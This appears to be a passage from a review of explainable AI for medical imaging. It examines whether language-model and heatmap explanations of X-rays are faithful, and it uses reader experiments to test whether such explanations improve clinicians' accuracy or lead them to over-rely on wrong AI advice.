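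The language model selects which tools to call and writes the diagnosis. With the tools, its specificity for enlarged hearts rose from 20.6% to 93.0%, and its sensitivity from 87.0% to 96.1%.

A physician can check the widths of the heart and chest on the image, as with the angles between vertebrae described earlier. But a ratio of 0.52 between them means an enlarged heart in one kind of frontal image and a normal heart in the other. Ranjit and colleagues found that confusing the two kinds of image was the main source of error for diagnoses with limits that depend on the view. An explanation that gives a measurement should therefore also name the view and the limit.

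They also tested the tools on 122 Indian patients with enlarged aortas confirmed by CT scans. The model found 94.3% of the cases with the tools and 79.5% without them. The group included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often the tools would cause false alarms.

### Which view supports a sentence

Current systems rarely link each statement to a view, and some cannot because they take only one image. The explanations in MIMIC-NLE all concern frontal images, and *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that does not use the lateral view "for simplicity". *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) lists several report generators that use both views to build a richer description of the image. Once a model has merged the views' features, its report may not show which view a finding came from.

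*RA-RRG* (2025) describes a system that keeps the views separate for longer. It retrieves short phrases for the frontal and lateral images separately, then a language model combines the phrases into a report. In a sample report, one sentence begins "The lateral view shows", so a physician knows which image to check.

But the instructions to the language model remove some of this information by requiring it to mention a finding only once if both views show it, and to use the frontal view if the two conflict. A physician therefore cannot tell when the views agreed, which would be a good reason to believe a finding. The conflict rule is also wrong for areas hidden in the frontal view, such as behind the heart. A simple improvement would be to keep a view label on each phrase, for example "fluid on the right (both views)" or "opacity behind the heart (lateral only)".

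Such a label would correctly show which image each phrase was retrieved for, but not what in that image made the phrase match.

### Altering the image

If a sentence depends on a region of the X-ray, it should change when that region disappears. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region that defines each disease and counted how often the model still reported the disease:

| Model | Disease still reported |
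|---|---|
| Trained on reasoning and cursor points | 4% |
| Trained on reasoning alone | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the untrained base model | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical model | 47.4% |

MedGemma still reported a collapsed lung in 75% of cases after the relevant region was blacked out. It may have guessed, or inferred the collapse from something outside that region, such as a chest drain. In either case, a sentence describing the edge of the collapsed lung would be unfaithful.

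The low figures are harder to interpret, because a model that seldom reports a disease will also seldom report it after masking. The base model was right on only 4.3% of diseased patients in the separate accuracy test. Yet it reported the masked disease in 19.6% of cases, which suggests that the black patch itself may have prompted some findings. Rates for the same images before masking would make these figures easier to interpret.

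Zou and colleagues (October 2026) developed software that runs such a test on every phrase of a report. For "small left effusion", the software finds the region of the image that the phrase seems to refer to, disrupts it and has the model generate a new report. It then checks whether the phrase appears in the new report and measures how much worse the phrase fits the altered image. It uses both results to estimate the risk that the original image didn't support the phrase. On one collection of chest X-rays, the method scored 90.2% at ranking unsupported phrases (measured by the area under the precision-recall curve), compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method.

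Phrases that deny a finding are harder to test. "No effusion" may still appear after the image is changed, even if the phrase was well founded, because disrupting a healthy region does not necessarily create fluid. This is one reason Zou and colleagues do not rely only on whether a phrase disappears. Their method also checks each phrase against the image rather than the diagnosis, so a phrase can pass because the effusion is real, even if the model based its diagnosis on something else.

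### Hiding a view

For a multi-view model, researchers could remove the lateral image and look for statements that only a lateral image could support, such as "the space behind the breastbone is clear". If these statements remain, the model is writing what reports usually contain. A stricter test would substitute another patient's lateral image and check whether the text changes to match.

Researchers do not seem to have tried this on medical models yet. In the closest test, Sharma and colleagues asked the four models in the table above to interpret a chest X-ray without giving them one. All four reported findings every time, including the two trained on radiologists' reasoning. In the earlier attention study, almost all of LLaVA-RAD's answers stayed the same without the image. A model that reports findings from an X-ray it was not given could presumably do the same for a missing lateral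 view.

Sharma and colleagues also reversed the order of a patient's successive X-rays. MedGemma described the course of the disease correctly in 59% of cases with the images in the right order and in 24% with the order reversed. Their own model, trained with cursor points, was correct in 95% and 87% of cases, respectively. The same test would suit flexion and extension images of the spine, because swapping the two should reverse the direction of a vertebra's movement in a faithful description.

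### Planting a cue

Neither test shows whether an explanation omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers can check for this by adding a cue that influences the answer and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Moll and colleagues on questions about chest X-rays. The cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of its explanations.

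Written reasons sometimes expose a shortcut. The model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* once reported a collapsed lung that was not there. When the researchers asked for its evidence, its answer cited a chest drain, the shortcut described earlier, so a physician could dismiss the finding.

But developers cannot count on written reasoning to show how a model reached its answer. Sharma and colleagues note that in earlier studies, such reasoning often sounded plausible but was disconnected from what the model computed.

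### Editing the reasoning

When the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhowal and colleagues (July 2026) tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, this way on questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Another language model altered one detail in each piece of reasoning, such as changing "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out which answer the altered text implied. The researchers then made the tested model continue from the altered text as if it had written it.

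When Bhowal and colleagues changed the meaning of a model's written reasoning, the answer followed the change in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the reasoning did affect the answer in most cases. The figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9% when the same altered text was presented as outside evidence, which shows that the result depends heavily on how the test is run.

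LLaVA-Med did worst when the changed detail was left or right, where its answer followed the change in only 5 of 29 cases. MedGemma's answer followed the change in 18 of 38 such cases, though it did slightly worse on density and location. When the altered text was presented as outside evidence, both models did worst on left and right. There were few cases, but mistakes about the side can lead to surgery on the wrong part of the body. A physician who corrected "left" to "right" in the reasoning could not rely on the answer to change to match, whereas a concept model's answer would change if a radiologist corrected a finding.

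An answer that follows the text may still depend on other things, and it may depend too little on the image. In the version with outside evidence, replacing the image with a grey rectangle made both models follow the altered text more often.

### How well language models read X-rays

General models have improved quickly. In September 2025, radiologists scored 83% on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test of difficult radiology cases, and the best model scored about 30%. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported scores of up to 57% for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

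A second version, with 200 cases and 16 models, followed in mid-2026. It gives full points for a confident correct answer, deducts the same number for a confident wrong answer, and gives none for "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists, so much of their lead came from knowing when they might be wrong. The Decoder gives no separate scores for X-rays, and the leading companies have since released newer models.

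In *CheXthought* (April 2026), three radiologists rated written reasoning for 300 chest X-ray cases from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced it. The average scores were 4.81 for human reasoning, 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The general-purpose models were weakest at stating where a finding was, with scores of 3.79 for GPT 5.2 and 3.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. For mammograms, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (March 2026) reported that GPT-5 was considerably better than earlier models but not quite ready for independent use.

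Specialised models do well on some tests. Mall and colleagues, who work for the developer, reported in July 2026 that, of the systems they tested, only Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed a simulated British radiology exam. The model has not been approved for clinical use. In a 2025 evaluation they cite, reviewers found 65.4% of its predecessor's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

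Invented and missed findings remain a problem. Mall and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which the rate of invented findings ranged from 5.7% for that predecessor to 53.8% for MedRAX. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) shows a case in which one of five models left an emergency patient's large collapsed lung out of its report. Tests for invented findings can also be too easy to pass. In the yes-or-no part of *HalluCXR* (2026), a model could score 79% by always answering "yes".

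A model that scores well on questions may still do poorly on rare conditions at a new hospital. Ranjit and colleagues tested an earlier version of CARE-X, which had scored 90.8% on the chest X-ray questions, on 1,047 X-rays from an Indian hospital group. For fractures, it had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%, even though they had chosen the cut-off on the same images. MedGemma detected 5% of the fractures. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, CARE-X would flag 31 of them along with 342 patients without one, so about 8% of the patients it flagged would have a fracture.

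## Whether explanations raise diagnostic accuracy

Tests on a model can show whether an explanation is faithful, but not whether it helps physicians diagnose. Researchers use reader experiments to measure that, having clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with different kinds of assistance. To isolate the explanation's effect, they need to compare clinicians who see a model's diagnosis with an explanation to clinicians who see the same diagnosis without one. If the comparison group has no AI at all, the measured effect also includes the effect of seeing the diagnosis.

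In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, described by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction alone. Adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made in response to the heatmaps were wrong.

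### Adding a heatmap to the same AI score

The best evidence that a heatmap can help radiologists read X-rays comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. Every radiologist saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

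The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The paper reports balanced accuracy and sensitivity, and the specificities below are calculated from those two figures.

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Specificity | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
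| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The gain of 4.7 points has an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 8.3. All of it came from fewer false alarms, and the heatmaps did not help radiologists find more lesions. Heatmaps reduced the number of healthy images that the average radiologist wrongly flagged from about 14 of 43 to about 10. That would be a worthwhile improvement in a clinic, where each false alarm can lead to a CT scan.

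The last two rows suggest that this happened because radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI rarely raised false alarms, so agreeing with it more often would lead radiologists to raise fewer themselves. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a greater willingness to follow the AI, with little improvement in telling its good advice from its bad.

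How much this willingness helps depends on the AI's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $a$ the rise in how often physicians follow correct advice, and $b$ the fall in how often they overrule wrong advice. Their accuracy then changes by

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b.$$

The AI was right on 45 of the 50 images, so the change is 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 points of ordinary accuracy. If the AI had been right only 70% of the time, the same shifts would have added about 4.7 points. Below about 42%, they would have lowered accuracy. This is a rough calculation, because $b$ comes from only five images and physicians might behave differently with a worse AI.

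Senoner and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how accurate the AI was. Telling them that it correctly cleared 93% of healthy images might have produced some of the same gain without any heatmap. Adding a third group that received this figure but no heatmaps would be an easy way to test this.

The same team ran a parallel experiment in which 48 factory workers checked pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers with heatmaps followed correct advice more often (98.6% against 93.5%) and also overruled wrong advice more often (96.9% against 86.4%), so in this task the heatmaps helped people recognise the AI's errors. A worker can probably confirm at a glance that a component is missing, but a faint shadow on a lung may remain doubtful even after someone points to it. The factory heatmaps also marked differences from a faultless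 product, and no such standard exists for a patient's chest.

### When the advice is always right

In the experiment on marked X-rays mentioned earlier, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023) gave physicians only correct advice. Each physician diagnosed eight patients using written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the disease was. The team attributed the advice sometimes to an AI and sometimes to an experienced radiologist.

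The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the emergency and internal medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). These gains are only about 2 points apart, and the statistical model included no test of whether they differed, although the title emphasises the benefit to non-radiologists. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The analysis covered only six patients, after excluding one whose normal X-ray had nothing to mark and another whose marks were missing because of a technical fault.

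Since all the advice was correct, a physician who followed it blindly would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish better judgement from greater compliance. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI raised accuracy by 4.2 points among non-radiologists and 3.2 among radiologists, nearly as much as the marks did. The gain was not significant in either group alone, but the label's effect was significant when all the physicians were analysed together. The label contains no information about the patient, so it can hardly have improved anyone's reading of the X-ray, which makes greater compliance a serious possibility.

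### Boxes or example images

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. It involved 220 American physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in emergency or internal medicine. They read eight chest cases, apparently from the same eight patients that Gaube and colleagues used, so the two experiments are not fully independent. Each case had a frontal view and, where one existed, a lateral view.

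The physicians studied the images before they saw any advice. The advice came with a confidence figure and an explanation. In half of the design, the explanation was a set of boxes around the important regions. In the other half, it was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis from another patient, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a good AI. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

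| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians shown boxes were clearly more accurate than those shown example images when the advice was right. They were slightly less accurate when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Over all cases, physicians with boxes were right 75.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those with example images.

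When the advice was correct, the advantage of boxes over example images came largely from two patients. For a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example image. This makes sense because an image of someone else's broken rib does not show a physician which of this patient's ribs to examine. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a collapsed right lung, both groups scored 97%.

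When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if its stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The study used eight cases and compared many subgroups, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

No group received the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes were better than a diagnosis alone or the example images were worse. The result also provides little evidence about prototype models, which can show where each match lies, because physicians in this study saw a whole X-ray and had to find the resemblance themselves.

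### Sentences, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include cases without explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of radiologists' explanations described earlier. The team chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

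Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants took 36.0 seconds per image without explanations and 43.1 seconds with both kinds. They ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, so their preferences did not reflect what helped them.

Opposing effects cancelled out in the overall result. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When a right answer came with a good explanation, or a wrong answer with a poor one, participants who saw both the heatmap and the text were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw neither. In the other cases, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

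A physician cannot tell in advance whether the model has diagnosed a case correctly. But developers could measure how often the model's explanations are worse when its diagnoses are wrong. If they rarely are, showing them to physicians is unlikely to help.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several formats of written explanation on 101 American radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and CT or MRI images, so the results may not carry over to X-rays. A control group worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the paper appeared in April.

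| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups did not receive the same diagnoses. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. That one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if nearly every radiologist followed it.

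Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they kept only the patients for whom every format was equally right or wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these patients with the reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this check excludes patients for whom the AI's help could have made the most difference. Second, they ran a regression over all the patients that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy (p = 0.016), but few of the 20 patients provide evidence that distinguishes the formats.

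They suggest that reasoning helps because physicians can spot its flaws. Their data support this when reasoning is compared with the list, whose wrong top answers radiologists followed much more often, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis and its few words of comment. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct answers. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their scores.

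Asking a language model to reason first can change its diagnosis, a problem with the design that heatmap experiments avoid. For a cleaner test, researchers could have the model reason once about each patient, then show half of the radiologists the reasoning and the other half only the conclusion.

### Fractures of the spine

Several small experiments in Italy tested explanations with doctors who were looking for broken vertebrae on X-rays. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues ran a pilot with seven doctors and found that accuracy rose significantly with heatmaps, although the doctors did not rate the maps as significantly useful.

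*Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, reports that explainable AI had a "clear and positive impact" on diagnosis. Yet Ud Din and colleagues cite the same experiment, with 16 orthopaedists, as one in which adding heatmaps to the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy. Both accounts could be right if the positive one includes the effect of the predictions themselves. Crediting that effect to the explanations would be the same mistake as crediting heatmaps with the neurosurgeons' full 6-point gain.

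The design of a heatmap may also matter. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) compared maps from two layers of the same network. Doctors were more accurate with maps from the earlier layer, which highlighted smaller anatomical landmarks. The difference was clearest among experienced doctors. The study also tested colours that showed which diagnosis the model had predicted, as a physician in a previous study had suggested, but every group was more accurate with the usual colours. A null result for one style of heatmap therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from another, but trying many styles makes it more likely that one will look better by chance.

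Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tested similar cases as explanations, without showing the doctors any AI diagnosis. Sixteen orthopaedists each judged 18 spine X-rays. After each judgement, the software showed three similar X-rays from other patients, two that matched the doctor's diagnosis and one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor could then revise the judgement.

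Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 opinions, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. The published test treats the opinions before and after as separate samples. A paired test suits the design better, but it still gives a p-value of about 0.2. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations, and a second look alone might have corrected a few mistakes.

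Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six residents did, although the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents may have become fixed on their first answers. The residents also started with higher accuracy than the specialists (83% against 76%), so they had less room to improve.

### What the 2026 review adds

Ud Din and colleagues tried to bring this literature together in May 2026. Their 51 studies, 20 of them on X-rays, all had clinicians evaluate explanations of medical images. The review counts how many studies reported each direction of effect, among those that measured an outcome explicitly:

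| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two thirds of the studies that measured decisions reported that explanations improved them. This count is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it gives a study with four clinicians the same weight as one with 40 and combines studies that compared explained AI with unexplained AI and studies that compared it with no AI.

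Neither of the review's two examples of improved accuracy shows that an explanation made doctors significantly more accurate. In the first, the orthopaedists' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which is described as significant in the review but not in the original paper. In the second, the neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the AI's prediction.

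The studies were also mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the review rates 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. If a study split 10 clinicians into two equal groups, and their scores varied as much as the radiologists' scores did in the lung lesion experiment, the true difference would have to be about 19 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is four times the improvement from heatmaps in that experiment. Studies in which the same clinicians work both with and without explanations can detect smaller effects, although 10 clinicians is still a small sample.

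Only eight studies had a low risk of bias, and the review describes no gain in accuracy from an explanation in any of them. Apart from the neurosurgery experiment, the clearest test involved 28 clinicians and breast cancer images. More detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with the simplest AI display. Several of the other low-risk studies measured trust, understanding or satisfaction instead of accuracy.

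The review is more hopeful about explanations that use examples, including counterfactual images. Its strongest evidence for counterfactual images is an experiment in which 118 participants understood and trusted them more than two kinds of heatmap. But the participants were not medical experts, and the results it describes concern what they thought of the explanations, so the experiment can't show that counterfactual images help physicians diagnose. The evidence that similar cases improve accuracy comes partly from the orthopaedic experiment, whose gain was not statistically significant.

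Few studies have tested whether concept-based explanations raise diagnostic accuracy. For prostate MRI, the review contrasts two small experiments. In one, ten radiologists were no better at finding lesions with post hoc explanations, while in the other, seven scored lesions more accurately with an interactive display of named findings. Because the experiments differed in design, they give reason to compare the two formats directly but don't yet show which is better.

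The review omits some of the most informative experiments. It excluded explanations made by hand, which ruled out a randomised experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, as well as work such as that of Gaube and colleagues. The studies by Senoner and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues used computed heatmaps, so that rule does not explain their absence. The search required words related to surveys or questionnaires, so it may have missed experiments that mainly measured performance. It also ended in November 2025, before the GPT-4 experiment appeared.

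### Explaining one view or several

None of these experiments varied how many views came with an explanation, so it is unknown whether a second heatmap helps physicians. The comparison of boxes and example images included lateral views where they existed. In the others, participants mostly made each diagnosis from a single X-ray.

A direct test would give every physician the same two images and the same diagnosis from a two-view model. One group would see no explanation, a second would see a heatmap on the frontal view, and a third would see heatmaps on both views. The cases should include lesions that show only in the lateral view, since the rib fracture result suggests that marks help most when a finding is hard to locate. They should also include enough wrong diagnoses from the model to show whether a second heatmap just makes physicians agree with it more, whether or not it is right.

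Such an experiment would need about 360 radiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain in balanced accuracy from an extra heatmap, if radiologists varied as much as they did in the lung lesion experiment. It would need considerably fewer if each radiologist worked under all three conditions, with different but equally difficult cases in each.

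## What explanations do when the model is wrong

In the lung lesion experiment, radiologists who saw heatmaps followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only makes physicians trust a model more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

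### Why more trust is not the goal

A useful explanation raises two rates, the share of right advice that physicians accept ($A$) and the share of wrong advice that they reject ($R$). If $p$ is again the share of yes-or-no cases that the model gets right, the physicians' accuracy is

$$pA+(1-p)R.$$

Suppose a physician reads 100 X-rays with a model that is right about 80 of them. The table compares two invented explanations with no explanation:

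| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Cases where the physician agrees with the model | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| Correct diagnoses | 78 | 76 | 84 |

When given the persuasive explanation, the physician agrees with the model more often and would probably report more trust in the model, but makes more mistakes. The useful explanation raises accuracy by six points and hardly changes agreement. A hospital that measured only trust or agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

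Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured what happens when the advice is wrong. The two rates alone do not show how much the model influenced clinicians, because a clinician might have made the same mistake without it, especially on a difficult image. An experiment also needs to measure how accurate clinicians are without the model.

### A systematically biased model

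The Hospitalist describes an experiment of this kind, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

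Jabbour and colleagues had participants assess two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, participants saw predictions from a standard model. For the other three, they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, which makes consistent errors for some kinds of patient. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

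Without AI, 73.0% of the participants' assessments were correct. The AI changed this as follows:

| | Change in accuracy, in points | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

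Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and this was not statistically significant (range −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave participants about four points worse off than with no AI. Each patient required three assessments, so a loss of 11.3 points means roughly one extra error for every three patients.

The standard model improved accuracy much less than the biased model reduced it. On these figures, showing predictions alone would lower average accuracy if more than about 20% of patients received biased predictions. Showing explanations as well would raise that threshold to about 33%, although chance could account for much of the difference.

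Average accuracy can also hide harm to some groups of patients. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart disease in women. If such a model worked well for men, a hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its diagnoses of women got worse.

Healthcare Dive also reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, or that text might work better than images.

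### Text can make wrong advice more convincing

Kayser and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that text alone would help. When the AI was wrong, their participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together.

Text explanations were most misleading when much of their content was true. When the AI was wrong but radiologists had rated the text as relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. A model might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A doctor who checks the description will find it accurate and may then accept the diagnosis too.

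Participants also tended to agree with the AI when the text explanation was poor. This helped them when the AI was right, since they were 6.6 points more accurate with poor text than with a poor heatmap. Overall, they agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases with text and in an average of 63.8% with the other types of explanation. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

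Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But text explanations seem to have made participants more willing to agree with the model and no better at recognising its errors. Adding a heatmap reduced the problem, perhaps because a highlight in an odd place made a fluent sentence less convincing.

### Wrong suggestions about two mammography views

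*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the use of a multi-view model. In it, 92 radiologists each read 15 mammography examinations, which included a CC and an MLO view of each breast. They scored each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, giving 2,760 decisions in total.

Radiologists could click to see an AI suggestion for each breast. The team had written these suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong, six by one step on the scale and two by two steps. The radiologists gave the correct score in 78% of decisions when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The wrong suggestions may have fallen on harder cases, but the radiologists mostly erred in the same direction as the suggestions, so the suggestions probably caused many of the errors.

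Some radiologists saw only the AI's suggestion. Others could also open a heatmap, and a third group could open both a heatmap and a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the AI. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

The heatmaps may have been poorly suited to exposing the errors. A senior radiologist drew them by hand to mark the area most likely to be diseased. Such a map can mark the right place without showing whether the breast should be scored 3 or 4, and most of the wrong suggestions were off by one step. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit because the 92 radiologists were split among seven groups, four of which tested attitudes to AI.

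Relying too little on the AI was also a problem. The radiologists were right in 64% of decisions and the AI in 73%, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. When they scored a breast too high, they had most often seen a correct suggestion and gone above it. Making these radiologists more sceptical of the AI in general could therefore have lowered their accuracy further.

### More detail and lower accuracy

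*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes the breast cancer experiment mentioned in the previous section. The 28 clinicians assessed ten ultrasound images without AI, then ten with each of four increasingly detailed displays from an AI that was 81% accurate.

With only the AI's diagnosis, clinicians were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made almost no difference. Adding the tumour's location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and also marking areas of high and low confidence lowered it by 6.8 points compared with the diagnosis alone. Trust ratings did not change significantly, so the decline would not have shown up in a survey of trust.

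Over-reliance does not obviously explain these results, because clinicians agreed with the AI about as much when they saw the tumour's location as when they saw only the diagnosis, and slightly less with the most detailed display. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, from simplest to most detailed, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have lowered accuracy towards the end. A random order would have made the result much more convincing.

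### Radiographers trust an AI that agrees with them

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 British radiographers who write reports on X-rays. Each assessed 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, with at least two images per examination. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image, and then whether the AI had classified the examination as normal.

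The radiographers' majority diagnosis matched the AI's in 26 of the 30 examinations, but the heatmaps matched their findings much less often. In the 144 judgements where a radiographer had found something abnormal, the heatmap matched all the areas they had identified in 22% and none in 46%.

The radiographers trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, and trust was more strongly related to agreement with its heatmaps than with its diagnoses. But agreement does not show that the AI is right. A radiographer who missed a fracture would trust an AI that also missed it more than one that found it. The study cannot show how often this happened, because it used the radiographers' own majority view as the correct answer.

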